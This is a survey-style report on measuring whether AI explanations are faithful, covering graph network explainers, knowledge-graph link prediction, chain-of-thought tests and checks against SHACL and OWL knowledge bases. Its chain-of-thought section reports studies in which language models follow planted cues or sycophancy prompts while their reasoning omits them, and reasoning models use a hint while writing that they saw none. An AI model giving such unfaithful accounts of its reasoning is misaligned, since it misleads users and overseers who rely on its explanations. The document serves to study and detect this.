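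They also found that three common necessity metrics, including fidelity+, don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant parts of the graph. For example, in a one-layer network, a node receives information only from its direct neighbours, so in a chain of nodes u1 ← u2 ← u3 and so on, only the link from u2 can affect the prediction for u1. An explanation containing only this link gets the same fidelity+ as one containing the whole chain, because deleting either cuts u1 off from all the other nodes.

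Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of randomly chosen links from the explanation. Deleting one link always removes the relevant one from the short explanation, but removes it from a chain of ten only one time in ten. In a test on GSAT, expanding the explanation from the top 30% of links to the top 90% lowered the new measure from 54 to 34, but raised an older metric that deletes links at random from 18 to 21.

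Perfect faithfulness is not always a sensible aim, though. In some graph networks, any difference within a node's reach can affect the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful explanations of such networks are completely uninformative. To be strictly sufficient, for example, an explanation would have to include everything within the node's reach.

Networks that select their own explanatory subgraph avoid that problem in principle, but *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selected subgraph can be entirely unrelated to how the network reaches its answer. An attacker could exploit this to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations also arise unintentionally. Their proposed metric reliably identified the bad explanations in both settings.

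### Subgraphs and logical rules compared

Subgraphs and logical rules are hard to compare because a subgraph usually explains one prediction, while a rule covers many. *EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compared them by checking whether each explainer's predictions matched those of a graph neural network. The logical explainers received examples that the network had labelled positive or negative, and searched for a rule that separated the two groups.

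The table gives results for one explainer of each kind on three knowledge graphs, which describe members of a research institute (AIFB), molecules (MUTAG) and rocks (BGS). Precision is the share of the explainer's positive predictions that match the network's, and recall is the share of the network's positive predictions that the explainer reproduces.

| Dataset | Explainer | Fidelity | Precision | Recall |
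|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | EvoLearner (logical) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.973 |
| AIFB | PGExplainer (subgraph) | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.948 |
| MUTAG | EvoLearner (logical) | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.956 |
| MUTAG | PGExplainer (subgraph) | 0.756 | 0.811 | 0.825 |
| BGS | EvoLearner (logical) | 0.538 | 0.435 | 0.947 |
| BGS | PGExplainer (subgraph) | 0.703 | 0.589 | 0.573 |

The subgraph explainer has higher fidelity on all three. This comparison may be uneven, because a subgraph can't classify anything by itself. Its prediction presumably comes from running the network on the subgraph, whereas a logical description has to classify without the network.

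The BGS results also show why fidelity should be compared with a simple baseline. The figures imply that the network classified about 36% of the rocks as positive, so a surrogate that always answered "negative" would have a fidelity of about 0.64. EvoLearner scores lower than that despite its very high recall, and PGExplainer scores only slightly higher.

On MUTAG, EvoLearner learnt its description from the network's predictions, yet the description matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched those predictions (0.718 against 0.694). The difference is small, but it shows that a description can describe the molecules better than it describes the network.

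### When a language model shares the work

Some systems answer commonsense questions by combining a language model that processes the question with a graph network that processes related facts from a knowledge graph. Developers often present the most heavily weighted path through the graph as the explanation. In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) argue that such explanations are incomplete because they leave out any reasoning done by the language model.

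*Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this matters by removing the language model's contribution without retraining the system. Graph fidelity is the share of questions on which the system still gives the same answer. Graph consistency compares the probabilities the system assigns to all the answers before and after the removal. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each set of probabilities is from the mean of the two. A lower consistency score means closer agreement.

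Suppose the full system gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the graph part alone gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The same answer ranks first in both cases, so this counts as full agreement under graph fidelity. With natural logarithms and equal weights, graph consistency is about 0.10, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to a maximum of 0.69.

Both measures assess the graph part as a whole, so a good result doesn't show that the highlighted path is the reason for an answer. Zhai and colleagues cite evidence that only counting how often each kind of link occurs can answer questions about as well as complex graph networks. If a system relies on such counts, a path through meaningful concepts misdescribes how it works, even when graph fidelity is high. Zhai and colleagues therefore also remove the most heavily weighted nodes and track how quickly accuracy falls.

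They propose training the system with a penalty for differences between the full output and the graph-only output. They report that this raises graph fidelity, but that is what the training rewards. By their own argument, the same outcome can have different causes, so agreement between outputs can't settle whether the path is faithful.

### Removing facts and retraining

Link prediction fills gaps in a knowledge graph, for example by completing "France, located in, ?". The usual models learn a list of numbers for every entity and relation, then rank the possible answers. The model learns the facts that support an answer during training and does not receive them as input, so researchers test an explanation by removing its facts from the training data and retraining the model. If the explanation is good, the answer should fall in the ranking.

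*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) defines a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training facts whose removal worsens the answer's rank the most. A sufficient explanation would be the smallest set of facts for which a new model trained only on those facts still gives the answer the same rank. But a handful of facts is too little to train on, so researchers use substitutes, such as attaching the facts to other entities and checking whether the prediction transfers to them.

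This substitute can leave out facts that an explanation needs. Suppose the graph connects Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France, and France to Europe. The three facts together explain why Paris is in Europe, but the substitute is limited to facts that mention Paris, so it returns only the first.

The way researchers summarise the ranks also affects the result. The most common summary is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank. A lower MRR after removal suggests a better explanation. However, the MRR can differ even when the total change in rank is the same. If two answers both start at rank 2, moving each to rank 3 gives an MRR of 0.33, while moving one to rank 4 and leaving the other gives 0.38. Lonardi and colleagues suggest also reporting the average change in rank, although a single extreme case can distort it.

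One experiment tested explanations of 50 predictions on FB15k-237, a standard benchmark. Kelpie, a method that can choose several facts, removed an average of 3.92 facts per prediction and worsened the rank by 0.58. When limited to one fact, it worsened the rank by 0.28, about the same as Data Poisoning, another method that removed one fact, at 0.30. The order of those two was reversed on mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which falls as ranks worsen, at 0.882 for Kelpie and 0.890 for Data Poisoning. Kelpie's large lead therefore came with longer explanations, and whether the extra facts are worth reading depends on the user.

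Retraining can also change a prediction when nobody has removed anything. Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Lucid*, include this as a control when testing their own method, KGEPrisma. They select 30 predictions that the original model ranks first, so the MRR starts at 1. These are some of their results on FB15k-237 for two models, DistMult and TransE:

| Facts removed before retraining | MRR, DistMult | MRR, TransE |
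|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| A random path near the prediction | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Kelpie's explanation | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| KGEPrisma's explanation (best version for DistMult) | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Both methods clearly find facts that matter for DistMult, but neither does meaningfully better than a random path for TransE. Wehner and colleagues explain that TransE's successful predictions were mostly links from an entity to itself, which the model had memorised. KGEPrisma's advantage for DistMult is large, but part of it could come from longer explanations, because the results tables don't give the number of facts each method removed.

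The objection to ROAR applies here too, since the retrained model may rely on a second supporting fact that the original model didn't use.

Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Removing Kelpie's explanations from FB15k-237 left an MRR of 0.82 in Lonardi and colleagues' experiment and 0.37 in Wehner and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams explained different models and different predictions. The 0.82 is close to the 0.84 that DistMult reached with nothing removed. Without a control for the other model, a reader can't tell how much of its fall was due to Kelpie.

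In *A Semantic Framework for Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations in Link Prediction*, Balbi, Bindt and colleagues (2026) add that methods produce explanations in different forms and that researchers often design tests around particular models and benchmarks. They consider only three of the automatic criteria they reviewed applicable to link prediction in general: faithfulness, completeness and level of detail. Completeness requires a known correct explanation, and level of detail has no robust metric. They propose a machine-readable catalogue from which software could select and run suitable tests. The catalogue would make it easier to apply the same test to several methods, but researchers would still have to agree on how many facts an explanation may contain and which control to use.

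## How is faithfulness measured when a language model explains itself in words?

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, but a tester can't score those sentences just by removing input features. An attribution or a rationale specifies which features to remove, whereas an explanation such as "Your debts are high for your income" refers to a ratio that may not appear in the application. Other explanations cite facts that the model learnt in training and that aren't in the input. So the tester first has to turn the explanation into a prediction about what the model will do when something changes.

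An explanation that a model writes after answering can't have influenced the answer. If the model first writes step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, that text becomes part of the input it uses to produce the answer. Testers can change the question and check whether the explanation accounts for any effect on the answer. They can also change a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

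### Adding a cue that changes the answer

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) summarise the experiment in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model received worked examples that favoured a particular answer. Its answer followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples.

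Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a version with four steps:

1. The model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers it.
2. The tester picks one of the other options at random and adds a cue in its favour, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. The model reasons and answers again. The tester keeps only the questions on which it switches to the suggested option.
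4. A second language model judges whether the new reasoning mentions the cue. If it doesn't, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

They also tried two other cues, one that put the suggested answer in the question's metadata and one that marked it with black squares. On three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the test counted at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful for every cue and dataset, and nearly all of it for the metadata and black-square cues. They also tested two larger models, including Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before answering). The rates remained high, though they fell as low as 65% on one dataset.

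The judge is a weak point in this test. In a sample that Zaman and Srivastava checked by hand, its labels matched theirs 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the texts mentioned the cue, so always answering "no mention" would have matched their labels about 84% of the time. The judge's missed and false mentions roughly cancel out in the overall rate of mentions, but its label for any single text is unreliable.

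*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. A judge based on the language model Claude Sonnet rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another language model rated 82.6% faithful. For cues that invite sycophancy, meaning agreement with somebody's stated view, the two judges' rates differed by 43 percentage points. Both overall rates are far higher than those of Zaman and Srivastava, but the studies used different judges, so the comparison can't show that one set of models is more faithful.

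*Lie to Me* also found that the models acknowledged cues more often in their reasoning than in the answer text that followed. The paper describes this as suppression of what the reasoning reveals. A simpler explanation may be that the answer text summarises the reasoning and omits many other details too. Either way, a user who sees only the answer text is less likely to learn about the cue.

### Editing the input

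Testers can also edit the input. In a test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023), a program inserts words that change the model's answer, and the explanation fails if it doesn't reflect the insertion. For example, if adding "seasonal" before "job" turns an approval into a refusal, an explanation that cites only the applicant's debts would fail. The original test needs a specially trained editor for each model and dataset. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe a version that avoids this by inserting random adjectives and adverbs. An explanation could pass either version by repeating the whole input, much as a rationale that names every feature gets a perfect sufficiency score.

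Simulatability tests what the explanation implies about the answer. A second model, the simulator, predicts the first model's answer with and without the explanation:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A positive result shows that the explanation helps the simulator predict the answer, but a false explanation can do that too. "Refused because of high debts" and "refused because of a short work history" both lead the simulator to predict a refusal, even if only one is right.

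A stricter test changes the factor the explanation names. If the model cites high debts as its reason for refusing an application, the tester can lower the debts and see whether the model now approves it. As with rationales, the tester first has to decide whether the explanation means that the model would not have refused without the high debts, or only that the high debts were enough for a refusal.

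### Shortening, corrupting or replacing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues left the question alone and changed the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tasks, and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They then ran four tests:

- For *early answering*, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- For *adding mistakes*, another model inserted an error into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.
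- For *filler tokens*, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- For *paraphrasing*, the original model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question.

One question stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly answered that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in its written steps, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an answer option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written steps.

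Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests with an area over the curve. It is the average share of answers that differ from the original across all the points where they cut or corrupted the reasoning, so a higher value means that the answers depend more on the text. These are the results for four of the eight tasks:

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
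|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on less than 10% of the school science questions. How strongly the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

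The other two tests checked whether the model used its reasoning in hidden ways. A model might benefit from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text contains. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which is evidence against this. A model might also encode information in its choice of words, but paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy. Later researchers turned the test with dots, known as the filler-token test, into a score for individual explanations. It counts the reasoning as faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer.

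### When the answer doesn't change

An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning was wrong about how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model can add 264 and 964 without writing anything down, and its written working matches the way it adds. If the working is replaced with dots, the model still answers 1,228, even though the working was an accurate description. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning which influences the answer can be unfaithful.

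Redundancy also affects Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. They conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks, and suggest this may be because a larger model can already predict the answer confidently without reasoning. In that case, the results show that larger models depend less on what they write, but not that they describe themselves less accurately.

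A test that records only whether the answer changed can also miss a real effect, because replacing the reasoning may greatly lower the answer's probability without changing the answer.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was faithful either. The model may handle rows of dots badly because they are unlike its training data, a problem that also affects deletion tests on images. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when accuracy fell slightly on two tasks as the rows of dots grew longer. Reasoning can also determine the answer without revealing why the model wrote that reasoning. For example, a cue may lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which then leads it to the suggested option.

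### When the explanation leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava object that the cue test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any answer depends on more things than a short explanation could list, including the wording of the question, and omitting some of them can be harmless. Suppose the professor's cue leads the model to recheck its work, find a mistake and write out the correct solution. That solution may accurately state why the model now gives the new answer, even though it doesn't mention the cue.

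To support this objection, they applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the cue test. With filler tokens, more than 20% of this reasoning counted as faithful in many settings, and 60% did for one small model with the black squares. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For the same small model, at least half of the texts that could be tested passed. This test is lenient because one influential step is enough to pass, and longer reasoning is more likely to contain one.

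They also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more attempts. They generated 128 samples per question and calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the suggested answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the cue, and the score is the average of this chance over questions. For the professor's cue, one model reached almost 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and the squares.

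Zaman and Srivastava regard the rise in faithful@k for the professor's cue as a sign of incompleteness, but faithful@k can be high even when the model rarely mentions the cue. If 10 of 100 samples mention it, faithful@16 is 0.84. They reply that if mentions were random, the curves for different cues should rise similarly, but the curves could also differ because the model mentions some cues more often than others. If it mentions a cue in only 1 of 1,000 samples, faithful@16 is below 0.02. Users normally see only one explanation, so the rate for a single sample is more relevant to them.

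Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. They write p(question, reasoning) for the probability of the suggested answer and calculate

direct effect = p(question with cue, original reasoning) − p(question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question, reasoning written with the cue) − p(question, original reasoning)

Suppose the probability is 0.1 at first, 0.3 after adding only the cue, and 0.4 after swapping only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.3. For the professor's cue, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the cue. The reasoning therefore carried part of the cue's influence on the answer. The reasoning model differed on the metadata cue, where the indirect effect was negative, so the reasoning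 it wrote with that cue made the suggested answer less likely.

These results support the conclusion that omitting a cue doesn't by itself prove that reasoning is unfaithful, but they don't make the omission acceptable. If an applicant's nationality leads a model to write a one-sided case for refusal, and the model then follows that case, the indirect effect will be large, but the applicant still won't learn that nationality influenced the decision. Incompleteness also can't excuse a false denial. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models used a hint to answer a question while writing that they saw none.

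### Causal Diagnosticity

The tests give conflicting results for the same reasoning, so researchers need cases where they know which explanation is faithful, much as they test attribution metrics on networks with known answers. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava create such cases by editing what a model treats as true, in a framework they call Causal Diagnosticity.

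In one example, two copies of a model are edited so that one encodes Rihanna as a researcher and the other encodes her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy but not the second. Because the explanation is false, a check against a knowledge graph would reject it even for the first copy.

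A metric scores both explanations for the same copy. It gets 1 point if it scores the faithful one higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Its diagnosticity is the average over all pairs, so random scoring gives 0.5. There are four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete statements such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals, while the other can only use the fact that they are cities in those countries.
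- Object counting changes which items belong to a category but keeps their number the same.
- Multi-hop reasoning changes one fact in a chain of several without changing the answer.

The comparison covers six metrics: simulatability, the four tests from Lanham and colleagues, and CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same parts of the input contribute to the answer and to the explanation. The tests from Lanham and colleagues are scored by how much the answer's probability falls. A larger fall is better, except in the paraphrasing test, where a smaller fall is better. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. It leaves out the analogy task because the edits often failed on that task and Zaman and Srivastava consider its scores unreliable.

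| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
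| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

The filler tokens metric performed best overall and was the only one to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Simulatability stayed close to 0.5, probably because both explanations in a pair imply the same answer and so help the simulator equally. The results also confirm that recording only whether the answer changed is too crude, since doing so lowered the filler tokens score on fact-checking with Qwen from 0.828 to 0.500.

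The success of filler tokens may depend little on whether a model used its own reasoning. In one variant, a single row of dots replaces the whole explanation, so both explanations in a pair become the same text. If both lead to the same answer, the probability after replacement is the same and cancels out of the comparison. The metric then gives the higher score to the explanation that makes the model more confident. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact placed in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that an explanation repeating that fact raised the model's confidence more than one contradicting it.

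The ranking also depended on the set-up. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, filler tokens scored 0.496 on object counting, even though these edits worked better than the prompt edits on that task. Most explanations in the benchmark were written to fit the edits. Paraphrasing ranked first when Qwen wrote the explanations itself, although those explanations often failed to reflect the edits. Model size had no consistent effect. Filler tokens scored higher with the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen than with the 7-billion-weight version on object counting (0.942 against 0.663), but lower on multi-hop reasoning (0.500 against 0.640).

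The results also depend on the scoring rule. The February 2025 preprint of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* gave no points for ties and concluded that all the metrics it tested often failed to beat chance. The published version gives half a point for ties and finds that filler tokens is the most reliable metric. It also notes that using the size of the change in probability, regardless of direction, would alter the results considerably.

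Several of these problems come from giving the model corrupted text. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead uses activation patching, which replaces some of the network's internal values while it runs. The paper presents this as a way to avoid unfamiliar inputs and take the model's internal computation into account. Zaman and Srivastava did not include this method in their comparison, so its diagnosticity on these tasks is unknown.

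## How is an explanation checked against machine-readable knowledge?

A tester translates the explanation into the terms of a knowledge base, then runs a program that looks for conflicts between the two. Because the program doesn't use the network, the result shows whether the explanation agrees with the knowledge base, not whether it describes the network.

### Four ways to write the knowledge

| Form | What it contains | Example |
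|---|---|---|
| Propositional rules | True-or-false statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if" | If the applicant is retired, the applicant has no current employer |
| Numerical inequalities | Limits on numbers | Years employed ≤ age |
| OWL ontology | Definitions of kinds of things and their relations, from which a program can infer new facts | Every bank is an organisation, and no organisation is a person |
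| SHACL shapes | Conditions that entries in a knowledge graph must meet | Every applicant has exactly one recorded date of birth |

OWL (Web Ontology Language) and SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) both work with graphs that store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Ana, works for, Orion". According to *xpSHACL* (Publio and Labra Gayo, 2025), SHACL is used to validate data, while OWL is mainly used to define ontologies and draw inferences. The two main kinds of SHACL shape are node shapes, which restrict an entry itself, and property shapes, which restrict the values that a relation links the entry to.

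How the program checks an explanation depends on the explanation's type. It can check a counterfactual just by inserting the numbers into the inequality, but it has to run a search to check a surrogate's rule. Given the rule "IF age is under 20 AND years employed is over 25 THEN refuse", a solver searches for any applicant who meets both conditions and also satisfies "years employed ≤ age". It finds none, so the rule doesn't describe any possible applicant.

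### Why a missing fact fails one check and not another

SHACL and OWL treat missing facts differently. *VISE*, by Purohit, Chudasama and colleagues, gives an example of a SHACL shape for lung cancer patients that requires exactly one gender, exactly one age and at least one treatment. A SHACL check counts the treatments recorded for a patient, so it reports a violation if the graph records none.

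An OWL ontology can state that every patient receives at least one treatment, but a patient with no recorded treatment doesn't contradict it. OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. A program that reasons with the ontology infers that the patient had some treatment that the knowledge base doesn't name. A contradiction arises only if the knowledge base also states that the patient had no treatment.

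SHACL and OWL also treat names differently. Suppose each applicant may have only one main employer, and an explanation lists both "Orion" and "Orion Ltd" for one applicant. A SHACL check counts two employers and reports a violation. In OWL, different names can refer to the same thing, so a reasoner infers that "Orion" and "Orion Ltd" are the same firm, unless the ontology states that they are different firms.

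Converting an ontology into shapes can make it stricter. SPHN's *Quality Assurance Framework*, from a Swiss network for sharing health data, automatically generates SHACL files under the closed-world assumption. If the ontology lists certain values for a field, the generated shapes allow only those values. The framework includes a way to specify exceptions, because such assumptions don't suit every case.

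This matters more for explanations than for databases, because explanations are meant to be incomplete. "Your debts are high for your income" doesn't mention a date of birth, so it would fail a shape that requires one, as would almost every other short explanation. The tester can avoid this by adding the explanation's claims to the applicant's full record before the check, or by using only constraints on what the explanation mentions.

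Sometimes the missing fact follows from others. Suppose a shape requires an employer, the record contains only the fact that Ana manages Orion, and under the ontology anyone who manages a firm works for it. SHACL alone may report a violation, even though the knowledge base implies that Ana has an employer. A blog series published by netidee describes two remedies. The first adds everything the ontology implies to the data before running the check, but this takes a lot of computation and can generate repetitive structures without end. The second rewrites the constraints so that checking the original data gives the same result. The doctoral project *Enabling Efficient and Semantic-Aware Constraint Validation in KGs* (2024) still listed efficient reasoning during SHACL validation among its unresolved issues.

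### Translating, checking and recording

A check has four steps, the middle two of which follow the SHACL procedure in the documentation from SPHN:

1. The tester translates the explanation into the vocabulary of the knowledge base.
2. The program selects the entries that each shape covers. SHACL calls these entries focus nodes.
3. The program tests the focus nodes against the constraints and produces a report.
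4. The tester records each violation.

Translating even a simple explanation into a formula requires judgement. To turn "Your debts are high for your income" into something like "debt / income > 0.5", the tester has to choose the threshold. An applicant with a debt of $15,000 and an income of $28,000 has a ratio of about 0.54, so the statement is true with a threshold of 0.5 but false with one of 0.6.

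The translation usually also drops the word "because". "We refused Ana because she is unemployed" claims both that Ana is unemployed and that her unemployment influenced the network. A knowledge base about applicants can be used to check the first claim but not the second, since it contains no information about what influenced the network.

For each violation, Publio and Labra Gayo record the shape, the constraint, the focus node, the relation and the value that caused the failure. In a medical example, Purohit and colleagues write a SHACL constraint for a guideline that advises against giving the drug Nivolumab to lung cancer patients with an EGFR mutation. Patient 2 has the mutation, yet two of the four models in the example rank Nivolumab first for this patient. A full record would help a doctor much more than a message that one violation was found, because it would name Patient 2, the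 relation "patient drug", the value "Nivolumab" and the EGFR constraint, so the doctor could see which prediction to question.

People can also use the record to find faults in the constraint. According to the guideline in the example, doctors don't *typically* use Nivolumab for these patients, but the constraint has no equivalent of "typically". If a doctor had a good reason to make an exception, the check would still report a violation. Stan and colleagues include violation reports among the minimal records that an organisation should keep for audits, together with links to the versions used. Without the version of the knowledge base, an auditor can't tell whether a violation comes from a bad explanation or a rule that has since changed.

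SHACL reports are hard for non-specialists to read, so Publio and Labra Gayo's system traces the logic behind each violation and uses a language model to explain it in plain words. *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL* (2025) does the same for engineering models, where the constraints also start as text. The language model's summary can be wrong, so testers should keep the original report.

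### Contradicting the knowledge, fitting it or following from it

"Agrees with the knowledge base" can mean that an explanation doesn't contradict it, or that the explanation follows from it. The difference is easiest to define with possible worlds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a world as one assignment of true or false to every variable. A world satisfies a statement if the statement is true in that world. In these terms:

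- A claim contradicts the knowledge base if no world satisfies both.
- It is compatible with the knowledge base if at least one world satisfies both.
- It follows from the knowledge base if every world that satisfies the knowledge base also satisfies the claim.

Suppose the knowledge base contains three statements: Ana manages Orion, anyone who manages a firm works for it, and nobody who works for a firm is unemployed.

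| Claim in the explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ana is unemployed | Contradicts the knowledge base |
| Ana rents her home | Compatible, but doesn't follow |
| Ana works for Orion | Compatible, and follows |

Whether a claim must follow from the knowledge base or merely not contradict it can greatly affect the result. Suppose that of 100 claims, 5 contradict the knowledge base, 60 are compatible with it but do not follow from it, and 35 follow from it. If the tester rejects only contradictions, 5% of the claims fail, compared with 65% if every claim must follow.

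Requiring claims to follow from the knowledge base makes sense when it is nearly complete, such as a lender's own record of an applicant's debts. When the knowledge base has large gaps, this rule is too strict because it rejects true claims that nobody has recorded. Rejecting only claims that contradict the knowledge base can be too lenient, because it accepts invented claims about anything the knowledge base doesn't cover.

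The knowledge base must be consistent on its own. If it contains a contradiction, no world satisfies it, and by the definitions above every claim both contradicts it and follows from it. A tester should therefore check the knowledge base for consistency before adding any explanations.

### Turning written explanations into graph facts

Written explanations are the hardest to translate, and mistakes in translation can look like mistakes in the explanation. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes a method for turning text from a language model into a graph. The method first finds the entities, such as people, organisations and dates, then finds all the mentions that refer to the same entity, and then finds the relations between entities.

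Suppose a language model writes: "Ana applied with her sister Eva. Ana left Mercury in May, and she has had no job since." The knowledge base says that employers must be organisations, that Ana has worked for Orion since June, and that Eva is unemployed. The explanation is therefore wrong about Ana, and a correct translation would reveal the contradiction. Each stage can go wrong:

| Stage | Mistake | Effect on the check |
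|---|---|---|
| Entities | The program takes "Mercury" to be the planet | It reports a false violation, because a planet is not an organisation |
| Mentions | The program takes "she" to mean Eva | It misses the contradiction, because Eva is unemployed |
| Relations | The program leaves out "no job since" | It misses the contradiction, because the claim has disappeared |

Haskins and Adams describe problems of this kind in earlier systems. One can fail to validate a claim correctly because of irrelevant entities or noisy triples. Another leaves out unnamed entities, so it checks less of the text. This second system would be a poor choice for checking explanations of loan decisions, because an explanation such as "high debts and a short work history" contains no named entities.

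KEA Explain uses a language model to extract triples from the text, then compares the resulting graph with facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, or with a graph made from a supplied document. If the structural similarity between the two graphs falls below a threshold, the system treats the text as a possible hallucination (a plausible statement without factual support). Low similarity does not necessarily mean that the text contradicts the facts, because a true claim that is missing from Wikidata may also lower the score. The system then looks for contradictory relations in the texts it flags and identifies the specific differences between the graphs.

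Haskins and Adams set the language model to produce the same output every time. This makes the check repeatable but not necessarily accurate, because the model can make the same translation mistake each time. When the comparison uses a document instead of Wikidata, the same method also produces the reference graph, so that graph can contain mistakes too.

When real violations are rare, even a low rate of translation mistakes can make a large share of the reported violations false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations break a constraint. If translation mistakes hide 10% of these violations and wrongly flag 2% of the other 950 explanations, the check reports 45 real violations and 19 false ones. The reported rate of 6.4% is not far from the true 5%, but about 30% of the reported violations are false. Testers should therefore compare a sample of translations with the original text, including some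 from explanations that passed.

### Violation rate and applicability

The violation rate depends heavily on how many explanations could have broken the constraint. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 explanations against the rule "IF the explanation cites a spouse's income THEN the applicant must be married". Only 50 cite a spouse's income, and in 10 of those the applicant is unmarried. The violation rate is 1% across all the explanations, but 20% among those that cite a spouse's income.

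applicability = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

violation rate among all explanations = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

violation rate among applicable explanations = 10 / 50 = 20%

The other 950 explanations satisfy the rule only because they don't mention a spouse's income. A lender can use the 1% to estimate how often the problem will occur overall, and the 20% to judge how far to trust an explanation that does mention a spouse's income. The 20% is fairly uncertain because it comes from only 50 explanations. If they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33%.

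The two rates can rank explanation methods differently. Suppose a second method cites a spouse's income in 400 of 1,000 explanations and breaks the rule in 20 of them. Its rate among all explanations is 2%, twice that of the first method, but its rate among applicable explanations is only 5%. A method can also lower its overall rate by producing vaguer explanations. "Your application did not meet our criteria" breaks no rule about income, age or marriage, but it gives no reason for the decision. Reporting applicability alongside the violation rate shows when a low rate comes from vague explanations.

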